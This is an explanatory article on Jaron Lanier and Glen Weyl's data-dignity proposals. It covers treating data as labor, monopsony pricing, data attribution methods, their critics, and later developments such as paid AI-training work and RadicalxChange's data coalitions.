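# Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl on data dignity and "AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology"

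## The economic argument: data as labor

Data dignity is the principle that people should have bargaining power over the data they help create, and a share of its value. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist E. Glen Weyl have argued for it since 2018, together and with others. They start from the idea that supplying data to a digital system is a kind of work. Someone who corrects a machine translation or labels a photograph helps build a product that a company will sell, usually for no pay and often without knowing it. Lanier and Weyl first argued that this work should earn money, and later that talk of "artificial intelligence" hides the people who do it.

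Lanier is known for his work in virtual reality. He founded VPL Research, the first company to sell virtual reality products, and now works in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer as "Prime Unifying Scientist", according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Jaron Lanier*. Weyl earned his doctorate in economics in 2008 and leads the Plural Technology Collaboratory, a Microsoft Research group, according to Microsoft's *E. Glen Weyl*.

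Lanier and Weyl each brought a book to the collaboration. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), Lanier used the name "siren servers" for firms that lure people into handing over valuable information in return for free services. One of his examples was Google's translation program, which draws on translations that people have put online but doesn't pay the translators. He wanted web links to run both ways, so that each piece of information would point back to its source and the source could receive small payments. *Radical Markets* (2018), by Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner, proposes several ways to redesign markets. One proposal would require owners to declare the value of their property, pay tax on that value, and sell to anyone who offers it. Another would make digital platforms pay for data. Weyl told ProMarket, an economics publication, that blaming lost jobs on better technology is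 "largely an excuse." He blamed market power and social institutions that had stopped changing.

Machine learning makes it easier to see data as work, because most machine learning systems could not have been built without examples made by people. Early AI programs relied on rules that engineers wrote by hand, and they mostly disappointed. In machine learning, engineers instead collect examples, such as millions of sentences that people have already translated. The model, a very large set of adjustable numbers, guesses a translation for one sentence. A procedure then compares the guess with the human version and adjusts the numbers to bring the next guess closer. After enough rounds, the model can translate sentences that nobody has translated before. Chatbots go through a further stage in which people write ideal answers and grade the model's attempts.

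### Capital or labor

The paper that joined the two lines of thought is five pages long. It was the last item in a session on "radically rethinking economic policy" at the American Economic Association's meeting in January 2018, according to Newport, in *A Diamond in the Economic Rough*. In it Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, contrasted two attitudes. People who see data as capital regard it as a by-product of consumption, owned by the firm that collects it. People who see data as labor regard supplying it as productive work that should earn pay. The authors (Lanier and Weyl among them) followed the contrast through five issues:

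| Issue | Data as capital | Data as labor |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the data | The firm | The individual |
| Whose efforts the rewards encourage | Entrepreneurs | Ordinary contributors |
| What follows as AI spreads | A universal basic income | Paid data work |
| Where self-esteem comes from | Life outside work | "Digital dignity" |
| The social bargain | Free services for free data | Institutions strong enough to offset the platforms' power |

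The authors used history to answer the objection that a thing either is capital or isn't, whatever people call it. Under slavery, and to a lesser extent feudalism, farm work was treated as a master's possession until reformers won recognition and pay for the worker. The authors also admitted that their two-column contrast between data as capital and data as labor is too simple. An AI system depends on computing power, programmers and the firm's own record-keeping as well as data, and nobody had measured how much each contributes.

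They argued that free data does several kinds of harm. One is that less of the money goes to workers. Facebook, Google and Microsoft were worth about as much as Walmart or more, yet employed between a tenth and a hundredth as many people. By estimates they themselves called "primitive," the tech companies also paid far less of their income to labor than the traditional 60 to 70 percent. They also saw a harm to dignity, because young people build real skills online, but the activity is treated as consumption and brings none of the standing that a job does. A reader who commented on Newport's post warned that paying people for the data they generate while scrolling would be like offering smokers a discount on cigarettes.

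One charge against free data is that it holds back productivity. When data is free, companies collect much more of it from people shopping, chatting and watching than from people working, because workers expect wages and employers guard their internal records. Platforms that need skilled judgment then resort to methods that don't reward the people who know most. They give labeling tasks to strangers who lack the context, or get users to answer for free, as reCAPTCHA does when it makes people prove that they are human.

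This argument has held up only in part. Large language models learned mostly from text that people had put online for other reasons, so free data took AI much further than Lanier and Weyl's argument would suggest. But developers later ran into the limit the two had described. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a long 2026 report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the industry had begun to worry by 2025 that progress would stall, because chatbots sounded clever but were still unreliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what counts as good work.

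How much people could earn depends on what one more person's data is worth. When the task is to estimate a single fixed quantity, such as an average, each extra observation soon adds very little. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so going from 100 observations to 400 halves it, and halving it again takes another 1,200. If AI worked like that, even a fair market would pay the next contributor almost nothing. The authors replied that machine learning moves on to harder tasks as data accumulates, and that some of these tasks can't be started without a great many examples. If the harder tasks are also worth disproportionately more, the value of extra data may fall only slowly, or even rise. For support they pointed to the dominance of a few large firms. This is weak evidence, because network effects, which they listed as a separate input, would produce the same pattern.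 They put more hope in data attribution, which estimates how much particular training data contributed to a model's output.

### Monopsony

The authors give two reasons why data could be valuable and still have a price of zero. The first is habit. The early web companies sought users without much idea of how to make money, and when Google and Facebook settled on targeted advertising, people got used to exchanging their data for services. The second is monopsony, a market in which one buyer, or a few, can hold down the price paid to sellers.

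Suppose that each extra hour of work adds a fixed value (its marginal product) and that the firm must offer everyone the same wage. A higher wage attracts more hours, but the firm then pays more for all the hours it was already getting. Its profit is highest where the two effects balance, and a little calculus puts that point at

wage = marginal product × e / (1 + e)

where e is the elasticity of labor supply, the percentage by which hours rise when the wage rises by one percent. If workers leave at the slightest cut, e is enormous and they receive nearly everything they add. At e = 1 they receive half. At e = 0.5 they receive a third, and at e = 0.1 about 9 percent. The buyer need not be alone in the market, either. Caldwell and Naidu (2020) note that literal one-employer markets are rare and that the modern theory covers markets with many firms, since jobs are complicated transactions and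 no firm loses its whole staff by paying a bit less.

The 2018 paper's evidence for monopsony was preliminary. The authors cited a study, then in preparation, that found elasticities well below one on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where "requesters" post small tasks for pay. They also cited their own unfinished work on a Microsoft program that gives people loyalty points for searching with Bing. They reported that the number of searches was even less responsive, but gave no figure.

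Later that year, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) published the Mechanical Turk study, *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*. They collected records of more than 700,000 batches of tasks and measured how much faster the better-paid ones disappeared, using machine learning to allow for differences between tasks. They also reanalyzed five experiments that had varied pay at random. In one, 1,800 workers in three groups of 600 were offered three, four or five cents to judge whether a product review was positive. At three cents 357 accepted, and at five cents 371 did, so two thirds more pay brought in 14 more people. The experiments gave an average elasticity of 0.14, and the 2020 version of the paper put the overall figure at around 0.1. Dube and colleagues calculated that workers receive less than 20 percent of what they produce.

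That last number comes from a formula that assumes requesters use their power fully, not from measurements of what the tasks were worth to them. Applying the result to Facebook is even more speculative, because people come to Mechanical Turk to earn money and don't come to Facebook for that. The 2018 paper offers only a plausible guess that a giant platform "almost certainly" faces even less responsive suppliers than a small requester does.

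The low elasticities also weaken part of their case. If e is 0.1 and stays constant, paying workers their full product would multiply the wage by eleven but increase the work supplied by only about 27 percent. The evidence therefore supports the complaint about who gets the money better than the hope that payment would produce much more data. Payment might still improve quality, but Dube and colleagues did not study this. They measured only how readily people took on work, and dropped from one experiment a group that stood to earn a bonus for good performance.

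### Three checks on the platforms

Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues looked for what the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called countervailing power, large institutions that can stand up to concentrated capital. They first considered competition from Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which depended less on free user data than Google and Facebook did and lagged behind them in collecting it. Sharing the gains with users might help these companies catch up. They doubted that a start-up could do this without a large partner.

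One user who withholds data has no leverage, but a "data labor union" that controlled access to its members' data could cut a platform off. Weyl told ProMarket that such a strike could be automatic, with software interrupting the connection between members and the service, and that anyone who went around it would be "scabbing" in full view of their friends. A strike would stop only new data, since the platform would keep what it already had. Weyl said he would rather prevent monopsony through antitrust law, and saw unions as the remedy for markets where that cannot work.

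Government is the remaining check. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already gave people rights to inspect, withdraw and move their data. The authors thought labor law was a poor fit because people do much data work while consuming something. They believed competition, unions and government would all have to work together.

Lanier and Weyl worked for Microsoft, which had a stake in the question, and they did not hide this. The paper says that Microsoft "might even benefit" if users came to see themselves as producers, and thanks its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, "for their encouragement". It also counts Microsoft among the firms that profit from cheap data. Microsoft's interest doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it is a reason to put little weight on the Bing result, which relied on company data and was reported without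 numbers.

### The forecasts in 2026

The authors called a market for data labor "practical in the near term". A large one now exists, though it covers less than they had in mind. Mercor, a company founded in 2023, hires lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to write and grade training material for AI developers. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relayed a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91 percent of it from companies that build AI models, and that about two thirds of its revenue goes to its contractors. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour for such work in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Developers now pay the people who know most, as the 2018 paper said they should, without a data union forcing them to. But they pay for commissioned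 hours, while people still exchange the searches, posts and photographs that the paper began with for free services.

The second forecast was a new class of "data jobs". Data annotators rank fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American occupations, as reprinted in Becker's Hospital Review's *25 fastest-growing jobs in the US*, but the list doesn't measure the number of jobs, which is hard to determine. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claimed "a new category of work" with more than five million experts in the company's network. About 30,000 professionals work on the platform in a given week, by the company's own count in 凤凰网.

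It is unclear whether these are the dignified jobs described in the 2018 paper. Newport wrote at the time that he was "not fully convinced" such a class of workers was feasible. A woman whom 凤凰网's report calls Katya had lost her content marketing work to AI. She signed on with Mercor, agreed to monitoring software on her computer, and joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. She liked the work and the pay, but the project paused after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training and sudden loss of access to work among the workers' complaints.

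Pay also varies far more than it would in a highly competitive market. On December 4, 2026, advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance ran from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. Some of that gap must reflect different tasks under one heading, but wide gaps are also likely where workers cannot easily compare offers.

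The boldest claim was that data labor could become "a significant fraction of national income", but it is far from that now. Two thirds of Mercor's revenue, at the $2 billion annual rate it reached in June, is about $1.3 billion, in an American economy of roughly $30 trillion. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting company's blog post, attributes to Time magazine an estimate that each major lab spends about $1 billion a year on human-made data. Ten labs spending that much would account for about 0.03% of the economy. For comparison, Anthropic alone has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

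The authors wrote only of "potential" and linked it to studies suggesting that AI might automate half of all jobs over the coming decades, so the forecast could still prove right. Mercor's own plans suggest otherwise. 茄子 reports that the company kept 33 percent of its revenue as gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 and expects to keep 56 percent by 2030, which would leave at most 44 cents of each dollar for the people who do the work.

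## The 2018 proposal: paying people through mediators

In September 2018 Lanier and Weyl made the argument to business readers in *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, a Harvard Business Review article. They wanted to replace the advertising model that funds most online services. Search engines and social networks are free to use because advertisers pay to reach people whose behavior the services have tracked. Lanier and Weyl wrote that more and more people saw this model as "unsustainable and undesirable."

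In its place they wanted companies to pay people for data, and people to pay for services that rely on other people's data. The Ethical Tech Project's *Data Dignity*, a 2023 newsletter article from an advocacy group, quotes the central passage, which looks forward to a time when "the customer and the user are the same person." A company funded by advertising does well by holding people's attention, whether or not they are glad of it afterwards, while one funded by its users has to offer them something worth the price. Lanier and Weyl expected platforms to gain too, because they would get better data and could sell better services. Most people would be both buyers and sellers, and presumably someone who used a lot and contributed little would pay more than they earned.

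Hardly anyone could negotiate with Google alone, so Lanier and Weyl proposed mediators of individual data, or MIDs, organizations that would negotiate over data on their members' behalf. According to *The Bold Idea Behind Data Dignity*, a summary of Lanier's version by the consultancy Xische, people who preferred a free Instagram to a paid one could keep it. Lanier mainly wanted them to be able to see what data the company had collected and how it used that data before they decided.

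A few businesses resemble a MID. *Data protection beyond data rights* (Duncan, 2023) describes Swash, a browser plug-in that sells its members' browsing data and shares the proceeds with them. But Swash looks for new buyers and doesn't do the hard part of a MID's job, which is bargaining with the platforms that already have the data.

### Working out a payment

A mediator has to know what its members' data is worth, both to set a price and to divide the money. Valuing each member's data at what the company would lose if that member alone withdrew can undervalue data that overlaps. Suppose that Ana and Ben hold identical data, and that either set alone raises a model's value from 0 to 100. If only one of them withdraws, the company still has the other's set and loses nothing. Ana and Ben would therefore each receive 0, although the data is worth 100.

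The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined:

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, then Ben | 100 | 0 |
| Ben, then Ana | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

The Shapley shares always add up to the total, which isn't true of the withdrawal rule. If the model worked only with both sets, the withdrawal rule would give Ana and Ben 100 each, for a total of twice what the model is worth. The Shapley value would still give them 50 each.

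But a company has no reason to pay Ana 50 for something it can get from Ben. If she asks for 50, he can offer his set for 40, she can come down to 30, and so on toward zero. Henderson and Prewitt (2023), in *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents*, describe such a race to the bottom, in which each person reasons that if someone is going to sell, they might as well sell first, and for less. If Ana and Ben withdraw together, though, the company loses the full 100, so they can bargain for any amount up to that. The example therefore favors a union, because Ana and Ben must refuse together to get any money, which they can then split fairly using the Shapley value.

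If a hundred people hold the same data, a union of 99 has no leverage, because the company can buy from the one person who stayed out. Real data overlaps less, so a union could work without everyone, but it would still have to include most of the people whose data could replace its members'.

Calculating exact Shapley values is infeasible for a large model because it requires training a separate model for every possible combination of contributors and measuring its value. With only 20 contributors, there are more than a million combinations.

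### What data attribution can do

Researchers therefore estimate. The best-known tools are influence functions, which approximate how a model's output would change if one training example had been left out, without retraining the model. In the usual notation,

influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the output in question, and L is the model's error. The gradient ∇L measures how the error changes as each of the model's adjustable numbers changes. If the gradients for z and z′ point the same way, learning from z also helped with z′. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the error, which helps determine how far those numbers would shift if z counted for less. In a large model H is too big to compute with directly, so researchers use a simpler approximation.

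Because influence functions consider one example at a time, they have the same problem as the rule that paid Ana and Ben nothing. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) list missing group effects among the method's known weaknesses. To test the method, they trained small language models on a body of text, then trained others on the same text without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or connected the two halves of a fact. If only the model trained on the full text learned the pattern or fact, it presumably learned it from the removed sentences, so a good method should rank those sentences among the most influential.

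The results for grammar varied widely. Up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked examples had the right pattern for sentences like "There are few cars," but at most 30 percent did for "The boy hurt himself." The figure for facts never exceeded 35 percent. When the model had learned from Wikipedia, two thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France.

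Some of these apparent misses may be correct. A model could well learn something about "The boy hurt himself" from "The boy hurt his knee." If so, most of the money for an answer about France's capital would go to people who never wrote that Paris was the capital. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered the Wikipedia model's score only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent, so most of its performance did not depend on them.

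These models were tiny by current standards, but the difficulty seems to persist in larger ones. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and others of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. More encouragingly, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, found that removing the sentences with the highest influence scores hurt a model's grammar more than removing the same number at random. Checking this by retraining took about 5,700 hours of computing on graphics processors.

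Different attribution methods can also give different answers. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that an ordinary keyword search beats the gradient methods on some tests and loses on others. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the risk that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supported their claim. In music, where companies are already considering such payments, *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) predicts that the choice of attribution technology will increasingly affect who gets paid.

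Attribution can now show that a body of text mattered to a model, but it can't yet reliably determine what each writer is owed. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistakes could lead to unfair compensation. A mediator might do better with a cruder rule, such as equal shares or a rate per word, which members could understand and vote on.

### Would the payments be too small?

The total could be enormous. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to have people write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They deliberately kept the estimate low by assuming that the writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a novel would cost $150 and the Encyclopaedia Britannica about $86,000, though the encyclopedia's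 fifteenth edition cost $32 million. Even so, the text for every model would cost at least ten times as much as training the model, and 300 times as much for GPT-4.

Several recent models were trained on text worth more than $10 billion by this method. But if a billion people wrote that text, $10 billion would come to $10 each. The estimate is also based on what it would cost to replace the writing, and a buyer won't pay that much if similar text is free elsewhere.

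*Radical Markets?*, a 2023 post on the blog Random Walks reviewing Posner and Weyl's book, said it was "absurd" to think that one more piece of data has more than negligible value. Posner and Weyl had already answered, as the 2018 paper did, that harder tasks may be worth more. Their example was speech recognition, where a system that gets 90 percent of words right is nearly useless because correcting it takes so long. The reviewer replied that going from 99 to 99.9 percent often takes as much data as getting to 99 did. Both can be right, since the last gain in accuracy may be very valuable and still be worth almost nothing per contribution if it takes billions of contributions.

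Posner and Weyl nevertheless expected large payments. They assumed that AI would grow to a tenth of the economy within twenty years, that fair pay would expand its output by 30 percent, and that two thirds of the result would go to labor, as in other industries. The people who supply data would then receive about 9 percent of the economy, or roughly $8,000 per American at today's size. This estimate depends heavily on the two-thirds share, which they borrowed from industries where a worker is much harder to replace than an individual user who supplies data.

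The reviewer did think it sensible to pay people for fine-tuning models and grading their answers, and the money has since gone largely to that work.

Another objection is that users already get a good deal. The commentator James Pethokoukis made this argument, citing a study in which people wanted $40 to $50 a month to give up Facebook. The Ethical Tech Project answered that the value of data changes, and that people who accepted advertising in return for a free service had not agreed to supply AI systems. A simpler answer is that the study measured how much users value Facebook, without measuring how much their data is worth to the company. People can value a bargain and still get a small share of its benefits, as they would under monopsony.

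### Would the poor sell their privacy?

*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) accepts much of Lanier and Weyl's diagnosis but objects to "data as labor." It argues that if data has a price, vulnerable people who need money will be the first to sell, and could give up protections that matter to dignity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar argument in *Why Getting Paid for Your Data Is a Bad Deal* (2020). It expected payments of a few dollars, which would leave the companies' practices in place and turn privacy into a luxury.

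Lawmakers have disagreed about whether companies may pay people for their data. California allows businesses to offer people financial incentives for it, according to *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024). The European Union's Data Act, which covers data from connected products, bars the largest platforms from offering users money or any other reward for sharing such data with them.

A mediator is a partial answer, because it could refuse a sale that its members would regret, or insist on limits as well as payment. But it would then have to turn down money on behalf of people who may want it. In the law review note *Data Unions*, Freedman (2023) proposes elected unions that would bargain over how companies may use data but wouldn't seek a wage for it, since payment could lead people to hand over even more. His unions would give people the bargaining power in Lanier and Weyl's idea of dignity,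 but not the share of the value.

### Is it labor?

Most people don't feel that they are working when they search the web. In *Is Data Labor?* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), the philosopher Jonker defends that intuition. He argues that we ordinarily call an activity work when it is important and takes effort, so that other people should be patient while we do it. If Joti is playing Call of Duty to relax and says she is too busy for dinner, her spouse can object that she is only playing a video game. Johan, a professional player practicing the same game, really is busy. Supplying data looks more like what Joti is doing. A professor who searches for an article is working for a university, but few people would say that she is also working for Google.

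Jonker then argues that the law protects workers because nearly everyone has to sell their labor, an employer can usually spare one worker more easily than the worker can spare the job, and employment contracts leave the employer a lot of discretion. Internet users are in much the same position. Nearly all of them give up data, platforms can do without any one of them, and the terms of service let companies put the data to new uses later. So he recommends looking to labor law for remedies, especially unions and strikes. He doubts that individual ownership of data would help, because people would sell it or give it away. He also doubts that breaking up the platforms would do much, since even a small platform can manage without any one user.

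This is a better defense of bargaining than of wages. Tenants also have little power against a large landlord, and they can organize without being considered workers. The business ethicist Tae Wan Kim goes further, saying in a quotation published by Carnegie Mellon University that we must decide whether we are "horses leaving digital manure behind" or essential workers. But no single label fits all data, because some of it, like a careful answer on a help forum, takes real effort, while some, like a phone's location, takes none.

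### Could payment make things worse?

Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) use an economic model to suggest that paying creators for training data could lead them to lose their customers. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* describes a platform, similar to a stock photography site, that sells work by two creators and images from an AI trained on that work. A creator who leaves the platform takes her training data with her.

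Without payment for data, the less successful creator stays only if people buy her pictures. The platform needs her data, so it keeps the price of human work low enough for her to go on selling. If the law requires the platform to share AI revenue with her, she can cover her costs from that share alone. The platform no longer has to protect her sales, so it raises the price of human work, and her customers switch to the AI even though it is no better or cheaper than before.

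In this model, both creators earn more and consumers lose. Anyone who cares only about creators' incomes should welcome that result, but it is more awkward for Lanier and Weyl, who also cared about the standing that comes with work. The result depends on the creator being able to withdraw her data, which most people whose writing is already in a language model can't do.

Payment could also entrench the largest companies. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of training text with the annual revenues of ten AI developers. The cost exceeded a tenth of revenue for eight of them and all of it for three. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties, which a company would owe only as its model earned money. They also present an argument against owing anything, which is that an engineer who reads a blog post about programming and later earns a promotion doesn't owe the blogger a share of the raise. The comparison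 is weaker for a system that is trained on nearly every blog and then competes with the people who wrote them.

### Data dividends

Politicians took up the idea quickly. In his February 2019 State of the State speech, Governor Gavin Newsom of California said that consumers should share in the wealth created from their data and announced that his staff would work on a "data dividend." He didn't say how much it would be or who would pay it, and the legislature never enacted one.

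Andrew Yang, who had just run for the Democratic presidential nomination, tried to get people paid for their data without a new law. His Data Dividend Project, launched in June 2020, signed people up so that it could use their rights under California's privacy act collectively to press technology companies for payment. It faded without winning regular payments from the big platforms. The act was of little help because it let Californians tell a company to delete their data or stop selling it, but not to pay for it. Duncan found that data unions in general were still "largely unrealised" by 2023. Those that copied labor unions were mostly advocacy groups, and no platform had to recognize them.

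### Who gets paid now

AI developers do pay for some existing text and images, mostly under licenses with organizations that control a lot of it. Kandpal and Raffel list agreements with The Atlantic, Vox Media, the academic publisher Wiley, Reddit and the image library Shutterstock. Unlike Ana and Ben, these sellers have large collections that they can withhold all at once. But they aren't accountable to the people who made the work. Reddit, for example, can license its users' posts without paying them. Shutterstock comes closer to the 2018 proposal because it has a fund that shares revenue with contributors.

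Website owners have also begun to charge for access. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the web, started testing a system that lets a site set a price for each page an AI company's crawler requests. The system is simple because nobody has to work out what the page contributed to a model. The money goes to whoever runs the site, and the system doesn't cover copies developers already have.

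A collective licensing organization would be more like a mediator. It would negotiate for many copyright holders, collect fees and pass them on, as such organizations already do for music. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* describes the case for collective licensing, which is that separate deals with every copyright holder would cost too much to arrange. According to *At the boundary*, the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson is more doubtful and stresses the prohibitive transaction costs of licensing.

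The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit over pirated books. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). That is about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, or twenty times what Kandpal and Raffel's typists would charge for a novel. The price had little to do with what any book added to a model. Anthropic faced a potentially ruinous bill because American copyright law lets courts award up to $150,000 for each deliberately infringed work.

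The case resembles Ana and Ben's joint withdrawal in that authors with little power alone won a large sum by acting as a group. But they won it because Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was itself fair use, so the settlement established no general right to be paid for training. It also gave nothing to the people who wrote the posts, reviews and forum answers that language models were also trained on.

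## RadicalxChange: from individual payment to collective bargaining

The RadicalxChange Foundation is an American nonprofit that Weyl founded in 2018 to develop and test ideas like those in *Radical Markets*. Matt Prewitt, a former antitrust lawyer who has served as its president, has produced much of its work on data. Lanier appears to have held no post there, though Henderson and Prewitt, writing for the foundation, trace the data dignity movement to his 2013 book.

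RadicalxChange's main proposal is the Data Freedom Act, a model law that no legislature has enacted. The Act would give legal force to the 2018 idea of mediators through data coalitions, member-governed bodies that bargain over their members' data and owe them legal duties. The foundation's own accounts date the proposal differently. Erichsen and Prewitt (2020), in *Solving the Social Dilemma*, say that the foundation "sketched a legislative concept" in 2019, while Hill, Prewitt and Siddarth (2022), in *A Comment on the Data Act, Europe's Bold Proposal for IoT Regulation*, call the Act "our 2020 paper." Most likely, the foundation sketched the idea in 2019 and released the full paper the next year. Prewitt and Weyl helped write the initial draft, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021).

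### How a coalition would work

Under the Act, a company that wanted recent data for advertising or AI training would have to deal with the coalitions. Each coalition would be a fiduciary, legally bound to act in its members' interest. Henderson and Prewitt say the Act also provides for auditing, mediation when coalitions conflict, and profit sharing between coalitions.

Prewitt's essay *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* describes what this might be like, as if from 2022, after such a law had passed. People choose a coalition that shares their priorities, such as privacy, medical research or income. They vote on its decisions directly or through delegates, and can leave for another coalition if they dislike the result. If a coalition can't agree on terms with the messaging service Slack, its members can't use it. This is the equivalent of a strike, and as in any strike, the members bear part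 of the hardship.

Prewitt thought that coalitions could not achieve this without legislation, because companies would otherwise bypass them and buy data from whoever sold it most cheaply. The law would also have to keep coalitions independent of the companies, set rules for disputes between coalitions with overlapping data, and let people delegate their existing privacy rights to a coalition.

He would have coalitions bargain over nearly everything, including a sensor's record that an unidentified person walked past a pharmacy on a Saturday afternoon. That would be hard to put into practice because the pharmacy would need to identify the passer-by to learn which coalition to deal with, unless all the coalitions negotiated together.

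### One person's data reveals another's

The simplest version of data as labor treats data like hours of work, which each person can sell or keep. Erichsen and Prewitt argued that nobody can control data this way. An inbox is full of messages that other people also have, so anyone who shares their email can expose everyone who wrote to them. Someone who has their genome sequenced also reveals much about their parents and cousins.

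*Too Much Data* (2019), by Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, had already modeled how this affects prices. In the model, a platform buys data from users whose characteristics are correlated, so each sale also reveals information about people who haven't sold. Those people then have less privacy to protect and will sell for less. The price of data can therefore be low even when people care a lot about privacy, and in some cases everyone would be better off on balance if the market closed.

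A simplified example shows how. Suppose that Ana and Ben each value their privacy at 1, so that each would need a payment of 1 to make up for a company's learning everything it wants to know about them. Suppose also that their traits have a correlation of 0.9. The share of the variation in one person's trait that the other's can predict is the square of the correlation:

0.9² = 0.81

Once Ana has sold, the company already knows 0.81 of what it could learn about Ben. He has only 0.19 left to protect, so he will sell for that. If each expects the other to sell, both accept 0.19, and the company pays a total of 0.38 for data whose loss costs Ana and Ben 2.

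Ana and Ben would both turn down 0.19 if each trusted the other to refuse, because anyone who sells alone loses 1. But the company can get around that trust by offering Ana slightly more than 1, which covers her loss whatever Ben does, and then offering Ben slightly more than 0.19. It would pay about 1.19 in total, so it would go ahead if the data were worth 1.5 to it, even though Ana and Ben would lose a combined 2. If they bargained together, they could refuse any joint offer below 2.

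A third person, Carla, resembles both of them just as closely but belongs to no coalition. If she sells, Ana and Ben have 0.19 each left to protect, and the lowest joint offer worth accepting falls from 2 to 0.38. So a coalition needs broad membership to protect privacy, as it does to win a good price, unless the law limits what outsiders can sell.

Removing people's names from the data doesn't solve the problem. In *The Economics of Social Data* (2022), Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan modeled an intermediary that buys data from consumers and resells it to firms. The intermediary profits most by concealing who each consumer is while giving firms precise information about overall demand. As the number of consumers grows, it captures the whole value of the information, because each consumer's data adds little to what the others have already revealed.

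The effects on other people can also be good. Henderson and Prewitt give the example of a customer who sends DNA to a testing company. The customer learns something interesting, but the test exposes relatives who wanted to keep their ancestry private. Researchers may use the data to diagnose genetic diseases, and insurers may use it to turn away people who are prone to them. The price that the customer and the company agree on doesn't reflect these effects on others, so it could lead to too little sharing as easily as too much.

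### The case against owning data

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen built a general theory on this point in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the "horizontal" relations between that person and others who share a feature with them. Companies collect data largely because of the horizontal relations, since what they learn from some people helps them predict and influence others.

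Paying someone for data affects only the vertical relation. Suppose that people with a certain illness sell their shopping records, and an insurer uses the pattern to charge more to everyone who shops the same way. The sellers agreed and were paid, but the others whose premiums rose had no say and couldn't have prevented the increase by withholding their own data.

Viljoen makes the same objection to privacy laws that rely on each person's consent. She wants democratic institutions to decide what data to collect and for what purpose, taking account of everyone affected. This could justify collecting some data that people would rather keep private, if the public purpose were important enough. Unlike Lanier and Weyl in 2018, she thinks people should have a say because the data affects them, whether or not they did any work to produce it.

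Weyl accepted much of this criticism. In *Why I Am not a Market Radical* (2020), he wrote that "data as labor" was partly meant to recall the labor movement, but had focused overwhelmingly on "bargaining for a share of the digital pie" and neglected who controls privacy, attention and the quality of information. He also called the example that opens the data chapter of *Radical Markets* ludicrous. In it, someone is induced to give an AI system information that is mostly about other people. Weyl thought the example overlooked perhaps the strongest case for data unions, which is that most data is social and individuals can't meaningfully own it.

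Weyl had supported data unions since 2018, so his reasons for them changed more than the proposal itself. The new reasons still affect what a union should ask for. A union that exists to raise its members' pay might accept a generous offer for data that will harm their neighbors, but one that considers how its members' data affects other people would sometimes have to refuse.

By the following August this was the foundation's public position. RadicalxChange's *A Letter on Data Governance and Democracy* (2021) called data "a shared resource to be responsibly governed" and rejected individual ownership as the basis for governing it. Weyl, Viljoen and Acemoglu signed it, and Lanier did not. But the foundation has not been consistent. A more recent page on its website, *The Data Freedom Act*, again describes data as "a form of digital labor" and promises ordinary people a new source of income.

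### Coalitions without a law

In 2023 Henderson and Prewitt reported that data coalitions had "struggled to gain momentum" without comprehensive support from lawmakers. Coalitions couldn't prevent the race to the bottom, and had no settled way to deal with other groups that had a claim to the same data. Henderson and Prewitt also doubted that lawmakers would help soon, because powerful companies would oppose any law strong enough to matter. Coalitions would first have to grow large enough to get governments' attention.

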